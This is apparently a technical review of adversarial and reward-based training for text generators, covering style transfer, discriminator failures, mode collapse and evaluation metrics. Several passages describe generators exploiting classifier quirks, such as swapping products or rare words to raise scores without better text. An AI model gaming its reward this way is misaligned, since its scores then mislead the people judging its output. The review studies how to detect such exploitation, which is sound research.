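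Style classifiers misjudge some sentences for reasons a reader would not notice. Luo and colleagues' classifier labeled 95% of real Yelp reviews correctly, but it assigned the target style to only 74.0% of human rewrites. They suggest that changing a few words can mislead it. Their model scored 85.6%, above the human rewrites, although the judges called only 54% of its outputs successful. Such errors resemble adversarial examples, inputs altered to change a classifier's prediction. *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (2019) acknowledges the connection, since its method also follows a classifier's gradient to edit a sentence's latent code. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much of their model's gain came from fooling the classifier.

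Li and colleagues compared classifier scores with human judgments for several systems. Their best system, which uses no adversary, deletes phrases typical of the original style, retrieves a similar sentence in the target style, and uses a network to combine that sentence's style phrases with the remaining words. They again counted an output as successful if people rated it at least 4 out of 5 for style, content and grammar.

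| System | Yelp, classifier | Yelp, human success | Amazon, classifier | Amazon, human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 73.7% | 14% | 74.1% | 7% |
| Retrieved sentence, unchanged | 95.4% | 25% | 70.3% | 17% |
| Style phrases swapped by rule | 81.7% | 21% | 68.7% | 19% |
| Delete, retrieve and generate | 88.7% | 29% | 48.0% | 29% |
| Human rewrites | not reported | 75% | not reported | 44% |

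On Amazon reviews, the classifier's ranking of the systems did not correlate with human ratings of style (−0.04). Li and colleagues found that some kinds of product get mostly good or mostly bad reviews, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize products. The systems were not exploiting the classifier, since none had trained against it, but a generator that did could raise its score by changing the product under review.

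### Style that remains in the latent code

An adversary on the latent code can fail without such exploitation. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder against a discriminator that was trained to predict sentiment from the code. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the encoder's codes.

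| Weight of the adversary | Discriminator's accuracy during training | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 1, the discriminator was barely better than chance, as expected in theory when the code contains no style information. Yet the new classifier could still recover the sentiment 86% of the time. The encoder had learned to produce codes that one particular discriminator could not classify while it was still adjusting to changes in the encoder, but it had removed little of the information. An accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training has reached its solution.

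Reward exploitation occurs when text gets worse while its score rises. Here the discriminator scored the encoder's codes rather than the rewritten sentences, and its low accuracy wrongly suggested that the encoder had removed more style information than it had. The rewritten sentences could still be good, because the decoder can learn to override style information in the code. A newly trained classifier can detect style left in the codes, but detecting reward exploitation requires an independent judgment of the text.

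Subramanian and colleagues concluded that removing style from the code was unnecessary. They replaced the adversary with back-translation, in which the model rewrites a real sentence in a random style and then learns to recover the original from the rewrite. On Li and colleagues' test set, adding an adversary to this model lowered style accuracy from 80% to 78% and BLEU from 25.8 to 25.1. Human raters preferred the model without an adversary to Li and colleagues' best system by 54% to 21%. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) describes a later line of research in which models change style without separating it from content.

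### Language models as discriminators

Yang and colleagues addressed fluency by replacing the yes-or-no discriminator with a language model trained on text in the target style. The generator's reward is the log-probability of its sentence under that model. An ungrammatical sentence gets a low score, and because the score is a sum over tokens, the individual terms show which words lowered it.

They first trained the language model adversarially, raising the probability of real sentences and lowering that of generated ones. Training often diverged, so for the sentiment experiments they trained it only on real sentences and then kept it fixed. It was no longer a discriminator in the GAN sense, because it never learned from the generator's output.

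| Training signal | Style accuracy | BLEU with the input | Perplexity, negative outputs | Perplexity, positive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' discriminators | 79.5% | 12.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Hu and colleagues' classifier | 87.7% | 65.6 | 115.6 | 239.8 |
| Language model | 83.3% | 38.6 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Language model and classifier | 91.2% | 57.8 | 47.0 | 60.9 |

The negative sentences written with the language model alone were more predictable than real negative reviews, with a perplexity of 30.3 compared with 35.8. Yang and colleagues noticed that the generator replaced rare words with common ones, turning "my goodness it was so gross" into "my food it was so good". The generator also tended to produce short sentences, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. To counter this, Yang and colleagues had to divide the loss by the length and force each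 output to be as long as its input.

Both problems arise because the objective is a fixed reward with no term for variety. A generator free to ignore its input would get the highest reward by always writing the most probable sentence. The loss for reproducing the input discourages this, but the language model's score does not take the input's content into account.

### Rewards for content

Xu and colleagues measured content by BLEU overlap with the input and combined it with the classifier's confidence, C, in a weighted harmonic mean:

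R = 1.25 · BLEU · C / (0.25 · BLEU + C)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. For illustration, applying the formula to the average scores on Yelp, with style accuracy in place of confidence, gives 0.015 for Shen and colleagues' system (0.93 for style and 0.012 for BLEU) and 0.26 for Xu and colleagues' system (0.80 and 0.22). A simple average would give them similar scores, 0.47 and 0.51.

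However, BLEU favors changing as little as possible. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, returning the input unchanged scored 30.6 against human rewrites, while the best earlier system scored 22.3. Only the style score discourages copying, so the generator is still rewarded for making the smallest edit that passes the classifier.

Luo and colleagues instead rewarded a rewrite if the reverse model could recover the original from it. This allows paraphrases, but it tests whether a change is reversible, not whether it preserves meaning. If one model always turned "chicken" into "beef" and the other always turned it back, both would earn the full content reward.

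*Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) rewarded a model directly on the measures of style and content used to evaluate it. The paper reported better results in both automatic and human evaluations, on tasks that included turning modern English into Shakespearean English. The human results are stronger evidence because the model was trained to raise the automatic scores.

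### Separate classifiers for training and evaluation

Evaluating a generator with a classifier it was not trained with can show whether its gains depend on quirks of the classifier that supplied the reward. Xu and colleagues took their reward from one classifier and evaluated the results with another, a convolutional network called TextCNN. Luo and colleagues used TextCNN for both, so their style accuracy is a weaker check.

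Different networks can make the same mistakes if they learn from the same reviews. Two classifiers trained on the Amazon data, for example, could both learn to associate certain products with good reviews. Xu and colleagues also removed sentences from the dataset that their reward classifier classified with low confidence, which made the evaluation less independent than it seemed.

*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) compared classifier scores with human ratings of style change for individual Yelp sentences. The correlation was 0.52 with one classifier and 0.54 with another. Comparing each classifier's predictions for the input and the output raised the correlations only to 0.54 and 0.56. Li and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.99 on Yelp, but they compared average scores for whole systems. A policy gradient relies on the scores of individual sentences,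 so a classifier that ranks systems almost perfectly can still be a noisy reward.

Mir and colleagues found no significant correlation between perplexity and human ratings of naturalness, which weakens the evidence that Yang and colleagues' language model made the text more natural. A discriminator trained to tell human sentences from rewritten ones did better, matching human judgments of which of two sentences was more natural 66% of the time. In all three systems that Mir and colleagues tested, settings that changed the style more also tended to preserve less content and produce less natural text. They recommended comparing systems across a range of settings, because a comparison at a single setting can make two similar systems look very different.

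## Why adversarial text training breaks down

A generator can exploit a fixed classifier's errors throughout training. A GAN's discriminator can correct its errors as it learns from the generator's output, but adversarial training of text generators often failed. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a chatbot on film subtitles. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the chatbot's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours, even though it had been pretrained.

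Between 2017 and 2020, researchers traced failures in adversarial text training to several causes. A discriminator can become too accurate to guide the generator, lose what it learned about earlier output, or rely on superficial differences such as length. The generator can also end up producing only a few texts. Some of these explanations rest on theorems about an ideal discriminator, and others on experiments, many of them with images.

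### Discriminator dominance

In practice, a GAN generator's updates often got worse as the discriminator improved, even though GAN theory assumes an optimal discriminator and a better one should therefore give better guidance. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained why this happens with images.

An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into thousands of pixels, so its possible outputs form a thin surface in the space of all images. Natural images probably lie on a thin surface too. If two such surfaces meet, they almost always just cross, as two sheets of paper cross along a line, and the probability that an image falls exactly on the crossing is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a discriminator can then separate real and generated images perfectly. Its score is 1 around almost every real image and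 0 around almost every generated one, so a small change to a generated image leaves the score at 0 and the generator gets no gradient. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however close the surfaces are.

They also showed how the gradient vanishes as a real discriminator approaches this perfect one. If its scores and slopes are within ε of the perfect ones, the gradient of the original generator loss, log(1 − D), is smaller than

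M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. The generator thus gets either an inaccurate gradient from a poor discriminator or almost none from a good one.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes over the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Its error fell quickly towards zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked very good. Over 4,000 steps, the gradient of log(1 − D) shrank by five orders of magnitude in the best case. With the usual alternative, −log D, the gradient grew and became noisier, and the updates made the images worse. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that these updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors are independent random noise, an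 assumption they conceded is too strong.

These theorems do not apply directly to text. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the generator can in principle produce any text that people write, and the two distributions overlap. Policy-gradient training also doesn't use the discriminator's slope. But discriminators can still dominate text generators for two other reasons.

One problem is that small differences between the generator and the reference distribution add up over a long text. The ideal discriminator's log-odds are the sum of the log-ratios at each token. If the log-probability of each generated token is on average 0.2 lower under the reference distribution than under the generator, typical log-odds are −4 after 20 tokens, which gives a score of 0.018. After 100 tokens they are −20, and the score is about two in a billion.

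Adversarial training can also break down because the reference collection is finite. A large enough discriminator can memorize it and reject everything else, including new human text. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reports that the discriminator quickly overfitted small collections such as the Penn Treebank.

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated images, which spreads out the two sets until they overlap, and then reducing the noise during training. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so text GANs restrained the discriminator in other ways. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the discriminator's input, a penalty on large weights, and a method that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. These measures make memorization harder, but they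 cannot remove the differences between real and generated text that add up over a long passage.

### Vanishing rewards

With a policy gradient, the generator learns from differences between rewards. If all texts in a batch receive nearly the same reward, subtracting a baseline leaves values close to zero, so the generator has little to learn from. The table shows four texts that a dominant discriminator scores close to zero. The last three columns give each text's weight in the update after subtracting the average reward, and the final column uses LeakGAN's rank-based reward.

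| Discriminator's score D | Reward D | Reward log D | Rank-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | +0.003 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| 0.003 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.90 | −0.37 |

With D as the reward, the weights are about a hundredth as large as they would be if the scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. A reward of −log(1 − D) has the same problem because it almost equals D when D is small. Using log D or ranking the scores restores the differences. Guo and colleagues pointed out that ranking also gives the rewards the same average and variance in every batch. But both methods also magnify accidental differences, such as whether a very poor text scores 0.001 or 0.002.

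Li and colleagues used this loss of signal to explain their chatbot's breakdown. If the generator gets worse for a few batches, the discriminator easily recognizes its replies and gives them all low rewards. These rewards don't indicate what a good reply looks like, and random sampling almost never produces one, so the generator cannot recover.

To address this, they followed each adversarial update with a likelihood update on a human reply, which gives the generator a training signal that does not depend on the discriminator. They also proposed a variant that weights each human reply by the discriminator's score and uses the reply only if its score is above the baseline. *Are You Talking to Me?* (2017), which describes training a model to hold conversations about images, also reports that human replies remained important alongside the discriminator's reward.

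De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained without a likelihood stage, so they made the reward denser. After every token, their discriminator estimates the probability D that the text so far is real, and the generator receives a reward of 2D − 1 for that token, which lies between −1 and 1. An untrained generator's complete sentences are all obviously fake, but some of its openings are more plausible than others, so their rewards still differ.

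Rewards can also become uninformative when the generator is good. If its texts match the reference distribution, a discriminator that must label each text as real or generated can do no better than chance, so the generator learns from random rewards. A relativistic discriminator compares a generated text with a reference text instead of scoring it alone. This helps little when the discriminator dominates the generator, because the reference text may win every comparison. It can be more useful when generated texts nearly match the reference distribution, especially if it allows ties, since subtracting the baseline removes a constant reward for ties. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) revived the idea for reasoning models after a critic that judged single answers had made training unstable.

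When the discriminator dominates, training curves show its accuracy near 100%, its scores for generated text near zero, and a shrinking spread of rewards within each batch. The spread is the most direct sign, because accuracy can be high while the rewards still rank the texts usefully. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried judging training by how close the discriminator's scores were to 1 for real text and 0 for generated text, but found this unhelpful. The discriminator could guide the generator well with less extreme scores, as long as it scored real and generated text differently.

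### Mode collapse

Part of the tendency to collapse comes from the objective itself. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that with an optimal discriminator, a gradient step on −log D is also a step on

KL(q ‖ p) − 2 · JSD(p, q)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The result depends only on probabilities, so it also holds for a policy gradient with log D as the reward. They saw the minus sign as an apparent fault, because it seems to push the two distributions apart. However, the whole expression equals 2 · KL(m ‖ p), where m is the average of p and q, and this is zero only when the distributions match. The real weakness is that leaving texts out costs little.

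Suppose the reference distribution consists of three texts, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One generator never writes C but writes A and B in the right ratio. Another writes nonsense 20% of the time and otherwise writes all three texts in the right proportions.

| Generator | Likelihood, KL(p ‖ q) | Original GAN, 2 · JSD | GAN with −log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes C | infinite | 0.15 | 0.07 |
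| Writes nonsense 20% of the time | 0.22 | 0.15 | infinite |

Likelihood training cannot tolerate the missing text, and the −log D objective cannot tolerate the nonsense. The original objective treats the two faults alike.

Alternating updates to the generator and discriminator can make collapse much worse. Suppose there are three possible texts, and the generator puts 98% of its probability on one and 1% on each of the other two. In each round, the discriminator is optimal, and the generator moves the 98% to whichever text the discriminator currently scores highest.

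| Round | Generator mostly writes | D(A) | D(B) | D(C) | Next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.95 | B |
| 2 | B | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.95 | A |
| 3 | A | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.95 | B |

The generator switches between A and B indefinitely. It never moves to C, because C always scores slightly less than one of the others. The average reward jumps to about 0.97 each time the generator switches, then falls to 0.25 or 0.35 as the discriminator adapts. A generator that matched the reference distribution would receive a steady 0.5. The cycling generator averages 0.63, so it would look better than the correct solution on a smoothed reward curve.

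Measures of variety show problems that the reward doesn't. Caccia and colleagues found that as soon as adversarial training began, the generator's entropy dropped sharply and its loss on unseen human text jumped. They also found that most official implementations of text GANs were prone to extreme mode collapse, which made published results hard to reproduce. Their curves show that variety fell, but don't distinguish a generator that jumps between texts from one that steadily narrows its output.

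*Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses an entropy bonus to try to prevent collapse. Like AREL, it trains the generator to maximize expected reward plus entropy, but its reward model scores each token. The bonus encourages diversity because it is larger for rarer texts. A text that the generator writes 10% of the time gets a bonus of 2.3, and one it writes 0.1% of the time gets 6.9.

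Shi and colleagues argue that this eases collapse because the generator's target distribution, which is proportional to exp(R), gives every text a nonzero probability. The argument is incomplete because the generator still minimizes a reverse KL divergence, which only weakly penalizes omissions when the generator cannot match its target exactly. Their results were still encouraging. On image captions, they measured variety by how well the generated captions covered the word sequences in real ones. Their method scored 0.66, compared with 0.55 for both likelihood training and LeakGAN and 0.51 for SeqGAN. People judged 55% of its captions to be real, about the same as LeakGAN's 54%. But Shi and colleagues did not test the method without the bonus, so the per-token rewards may account for some of the gain.

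Adding the same bonus to an ordinary discriminator's log-odds changes the solution, because the ideal log-odds, log p − log q, already favor texts that the generator writes too rarely. With the bonus, the two models reach equilibrium when q is proportional to the square root of p. In the three-text example, the generator would write A, B and C with probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its text would be more varied than human text because it would write rare texts more often than people do.

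Guo and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, sampling at a higher temperature during training. Caccia and colleagues argued that this backfires, because the generator can compensate by making its logits larger. When the temperature returns to normal after training, the larger logits make the output less varied. Their experiment with 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature supported this argument.

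A discriminator can also detect a lack of variety directly if it receives several texts at once, as in Shetty and colleagues' captioning system. It can then treat three copies of the same sentence as a sign of generated text, even if each is plausible on its own.

### Cycling and forgetting

In the second round of the example, the discriminator scores A at 0.98, up from 0.34 one round earlier. The higher score is correct, because the ideal discriminator compares the reference distribution only with what the generator writes now. But it also rewards the generator for returning to a text it has just moved away from. Catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one, makes this worse. Thanh-Tung and Tran (*Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, 2018) and Liang, Li and colleagues (*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual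 Learning Problem*, 2018) independently proposed forgetting as a cause of cycling. They see each new version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator.

Thanh-Tung and Tran studied a case in which the only real data point is the number 0. Suppose the generator produces 2. A discriminator that only has to separate 0 from 2 can learn a score that falls steadily as the number increases, so −2 scores higher than 0. The generator moves left past 0 as its score rises, the discriminator reverses its slope, and the generator comes back. They proved that for a simple network with one hidden layer, the optimal discriminator always slopes in one direction. When they added one old generated point on the other side of 0, the discriminator learned a peak at 0 and the generator settled close to it.

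The evidence from larger networks comes from images. Liang and colleagues saved sets of generated handwritten digits at intervals during GAN training, then trained a new discriminator on each set in turn, without the earlier ones. Each time, it became much worse at recognizing the previous set as fake. This procedure exaggerates forgetting because it trains the discriminator to convergence on each set, which ordinary GAN training does not do. Thanh-Tung and Tran instead tracked an ordinary discriminator's scores for a few saved fake images from step 10,000 to step 200,000. Each image's score varied as if at random, so the discriminator at times accepted images it had previously rejected. Tracking scores for a fixed set of old generated texts would reveal forgetting in a text GAN too, whereas measuring accuracy on current samples would not.

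The simplest remedy is to keep old samples in the discriminator's training data. If the discriminator in the three-text example trained on everything the generator had written so far, the generator's main text over ten rounds would be A, B, C, A, B, A, C, A, B and A. A appears five times, B three times and C twice, which exactly matches the reference proportions. However, the version of the generator in any given round still writes almost nothing but one text.

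Training the discriminator on old samples also shifts the solution the generator is trained toward. Suppose half of the discriminator's generated texts come from the current generator and half from an old one. The reward is then equal for all texts when the average of the two generators matches the reference distribution, so q = 2p − q_old. If the old generator wrote C 10% of the time, the new one would have to write it 30% of the time instead of the reference 20%. The old samples must therefore be replaced or given less weight during training.

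Liang and colleagues avoided storing samples by using elastic weight consolidation, which protects the discriminator's most important weights. It adds a penalty of

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the discriminator's loss. Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its earlier value, Fᵢ estimates how much it mattered for recognizing earlier samples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They let old penalties fade so that the discriminator would not remain tied to its poor early versions. When they added the method to TextGAN and trained it on image captions, BLEU-4 rose from 0.567 to 0.594. However, Self-BLEU-4 rose from 0.317 to 0.388, so the captions became less varied, which is not what one would expect if the method had cured collapse.

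Other remedies help the discriminator learn things that stay useful as the generator changes. Thanh-Tung and Tran recommended a gradient penalty, which penalizes steep changes in the score between real and generated images. The penalty makes the score peak broadly around real images, so the discriminator can reject many different kinds of fake. In their test, the old images kept scores below 0.5 with this penalty. Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, gave the discriminator an extra task that needs no human labels, to help it keep useful features.

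No comparably clear case of cycling exists for text GANs from these years. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained against past versions of the generator and discriminator, but this worked no better than using a single current pair. Either forgetting matters less in text or their other measures had already dealt with it. The idea is still used in other fields. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) describes buffers of old samples and running averages of the generator as common remedies for forgetting when a network learns from a changing generator's output. Cai and colleagues likewise use a replay buffer to keep their critic from forgetting.

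### Shortcuts

A discriminator learns whatever separates human text from generated text, and the easiest difference to learn may have little to do with quality. Suppose 95% of human texts end with a period but only 5% of generated ones do, while 60% of human texts and 40% of generated ones are coherent, and the two features are independent. A final period then raises an ideal discriminator's log-odds that a text is human by 5.9, while coherence raises them by only 0.8. The generator can therefore increase its reward much more by adding the period than by becoming coherent.

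The shortcut also makes the score less sensitive to quality. If punctuation were equally common in both sources, coherence would raise a text's score from 0.40 to 0.60. For a text without its final period, coherence raises the score only from 0.034 to 0.073, so with D as the reward, the incentive to be coherent is about five times weaker.

With an ideal discriminator, this problem goes away during training. The generator learns to add periods, which removes the difference and leaves coherence as the main thing to learn. The problem persists when the generator cannot remove the difference, as with the word blends that Gumbel-softmax generators produce. A real discriminator may also stop learning about coherence once an easy feature has brought its loss close to zero, though this explanation is plausible rather than proven.

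If the discriminator relies on a shortcut that the generator can copy, its accuracy would rise quickly and then fall during training, with little change in the quality of the text. A separate classifier trained only on the length or formatting of each text can show how much of the discriminator's accuracy comes from that feature. If this classifier does nearly as well as the discriminator, the reward contains little information about anything else.

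Discriminators can also miss obvious differences between generated and real text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues expected their discriminator to detect sentences of unusual length, but the generator learned to avoid both short and long sentences, and the discriminator did not penalize this. When they added a signal marking each word's position to the discriminator's input, the generator's sentence lengths became much closer to those of real text, though its sentences were still slightly too short. Weakening a discriminator so that it can't rely on shortcuts can therefore also hide differences the generator should correct.

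### Combining the remedies

Caccia and colleagues built a text GAN with six optional components: likelihood pretraining, leaked features, per-token rewards, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus and interleaved likelihood updates. They searched the combinations with 300 trials per dataset. The best versions had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they stayed close to the likelihood solution. This suggests that much of the benefit came from limiting how far adversarial training could change the generator.

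ScratchGAN (de Masson d'Autume and colleagues) shows that adversarial text training can be stable without pretraining. It combines per-token rewards and a regularized discriminator with large batches of at least 512 sentences, which reduce noise in the policy gradient. None of its 50 training runs, each from a different random starting point, diverged or collapsed. To measure quality and variety together, the researchers compared the distributions of real and generated sentences in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between the distributions was 0.084 for a SeqGAN-style model without pretraining and 0.015 for ScratchGAN. Larger batches contributed most to the improvement, which suggests that gradient noise is a major source of instability, in addition to the discriminator's failures.

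Researchers disagreed on how much to train the discriminator. Li and colleagues used five discriminator steps for each generator step, and Shi and colleagues got their best results with ten. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that five did not work and used one. These ratios are hard to compare because the size of each step also matters. In the best version of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' model, ScratchGAN, for news text, the discriminator's learning rate was almost 100 times the generator's, so the discriminator could still adapt much faster. They also tried starting the generator against a simple discriminator and later replacing it with a more complex one. This failed too, and they suspected that the two networks are hard to balance unless they train together.

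## Tuned likelihood models outperform text GANs, 2018–2021

A text GAN that trains stably is useful only if it produces better text than a likelihood-trained model. Most text GAN papers reported this improvement, but their metrics largely failed to measure how varied the text was. In 2018, several groups repeated the comparison with better metrics and better-tuned baselines, and found no GAN clearly better than likelihood training. Later GANs built on large pretrained models did somewhat better.

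### How the early tests misled

SeqGAN's synthetic test measures how improbable the generator's sequences are, on average, under the distribution p of a random network, the oracle. This score has two parts:

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = KL(q ‖ p) + H(q)

The first part falls as the generator gets closer to the oracle. The second, the generator's entropy, falls as its output becomes less varied. A generator therefore gets the best (lowest) possible score by writing only the oracle's most probable sequence. In the first section's two-text example, a generator that matches the reference distribution scores 0.50, while one that always writes A scores 0.22.

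Caccia and colleagues showed how much this matters by lowering the temperature of an ordinary likelihood-trained model.

| Generator | Score on the synthetic test (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Shi and colleagues' model | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

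At a temperature of 0.001, the model writes practically the same sequence every time, yet it scores better than the oracle's sequences, which get 5.75. The GANs may therefore have scored lower only because their output became less varied, so their scores don't show that they learned the language better than the likelihood-trained model.

On human-written text, BLEU overlap with a whole corpus has the same flaw, since a generator can get a perfect score by repeating one sentence from that corpus. BLEU also does not reliably penalize incoherence. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which chooses each word based on counts of what followed the previous four words in the training text. One of its sentences began "The bridge opens fire Dallas", but the model scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real news sentences at 20.73, because BLEU-5 checks only sequences of up to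 five words.

Human ratings can miss a lack of variety too. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) pointed out in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* that raters usually see one text at a time, so a model that can write only a few good sentences will do well.

### Measuring variety

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed Self-BLEU, which computes the BLEU score of each generated sentence against all the others and averages the results. A high Self-BLEU means the sentences resemble each other. On image captions, LeakGAN had the highest BLEU-4 (0.355, compared with 0.305 for likelihood training) but also the highest Self-BLEU-4 (0.848, compared with 0.583). The likelihood-trained model wrote the most varied captions of the six models compared.

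Self-BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports very large differences between implementations and notes that the original code may count each sentence among its own references, which would inflate the score.

Self-BLEU can also miss a severe loss of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues imitated a generator that covers only part of its training data by removing more and more topics from a set of human-written sentences labeled by topic. Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the loss. Semeniuta and colleagues recommended three other measures, which *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) had also used.

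The language model score is the perplexity of generated text under a model trained on human text. It measures quality but, like the synthetic test, favors repetition. The reverse language model score measures how well a new language model trained on the generated text predicts human text. If the generator repeats one sentence, the new model learns nothing else and predicts human text badly, so this score measures both quality and variety.

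The Fréchet distance compares sentences through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a separate network computes to represent their meaning. It treats the embeddings of real and generated sentences as two bell-shaped clouds and compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the real (r) and generated (g) embeddings. A generator that kept repeating one sentence whose embedding equaled the real mean would have no spread, so its distance would be σ_r² instead of zero.

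Both the Fréchet distance and the reverse score got much worse as topics disappeared. The Fréchet distance also got much worse when words were missing, which hardly affected BLEU, but it was less sensitive than BLEU to words in the wrong order. The reverse score detected all three problems, but it requires training a new model for every measurement, which took too much computation for tuning. None of these measures would detect a generator that had memorized its training text.

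### Comparisons with tuned baselines

Text GANs are sensitive to their settings and random starting points, so reporting only the best run can make a method look better than it is. Semeniuta and colleagues ran a 100-trial random search over each model's settings, then retrained the best version seven times. They trained the models on 600,000 short sentences. Raters scored the output from 1 to 5 and gave real sentences an average of 4.27. Lower is better for the Fréchet distance and both language model scores.

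| Model | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Language model score | Reverse score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.204 | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per token | 0.192 | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN with rollouts | 0.213 | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| Simplified LeakGAN | 0.210 | 0.352 | 35.9 | 99.5 | 3.22 |
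| Wasserstein GAN with soft tokens | 0.197 | 1.464 | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

The Wasserstein GAN came close to likelihood training on BLEU but wrote phrases such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into". The simplest SeqGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the language model score and in human ratings, but worse on the reverse score. Lowering a likelihood-trained model's temperature would produce the same pattern. When Semeniuta and colleagues tuned the GANs by Fréchet distance, the lowest generator learning rate worked best, which meant almost no adversarial training.

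In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) instead measured how well GANs predict human text. Some text GANs output only a token, not a probability for every possible token, so perplexity can't be calculated the usual way. The researchers gave the generator a prefix of real text, sampled the next character many times and used the frequencies to estimate the probabilities. A general bound requires 4.3 million samples per character for an error below 0.001, but they found 2,000 were enough in practice.

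Researchers trained text GANs on Wikipedia text, reduced to letters and spaces, and measured how many bits each model needed to encode a character. Fewer bits are better. SeqGAN needed 1.85 bits after likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training. At that difference, a 100-character passage of real text is about 16,000 times less probable under the adversarially trained model. Press and colleagues' GAN, which had no pretraining, needed 3.31 bits. Random guessing needs 4.75 bits, and the best language model of the time needed 1.19.

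SeqGAN trails the best language model partly because its network is weaker, so it is fairer to compare SeqGAN's scores before and after adversarial training. The test also favors likelihood training. It uses only real prefixes, so exposure bias cannot affect the result, and it heavily penalizes a generator for omitting things people write, even if everything it writes is good.

### The temperature sweep

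Measuring quality and variety separately often leaves no clear winner, because one model produces better text and the other produces more varied text. Caccia and colleagues instead sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety as a curve. If one model's curve is better throughout, that model produces better text at any given level of variety. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user wants.

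They compared the best versions of their own six-component GAN with a likelihood-trained model that used the same code with adversarial training switched off. The likelihood-trained model's win is more convincing because its search had only 50 trials, compared with 300 for the GAN.

For the synthetic test, they plotted the oracle's score for the generated sequences against the probability that each generator gave to unseen sequences from the oracle. The likelihood-trained model did better than SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own GAN along the whole curve. Only cooperative training, a related method without a policy gradient, did equally well, but it fell behind on human-written text.

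On news sentences, likelihood training again did better than every GAN at all levels of variety, both on BLEU and Self-BLEU and on the two language model scores. The comparison with LeakGAN shows why temperature matters. In Lu and colleagues' tests, LeakGAN scored 0.44 on BLEU-4, clearly beating likelihood training, and 0.67 on Self-BLEU-4, where lower scores mean more variety. At a temperature of 0.8, Caccia and colleagues' likelihood-trained model did better than LeakGAN on both measures, with 0.51 and 0.59.

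Real news sentences score only 0.38, but these higher BLEU scores don't mean that the generated text was better than human writing. When Caccia and colleagues chose a temperature at which the model's BLEU score matched that of real text, its sentences made little sense. Its samples were consistently good only at a temperature low enough that its BLEU-5 score was twice that of real text. The language model scores are therefore stronger evidence, although they may favor likelihood training because the models that compute them were also trained that way.

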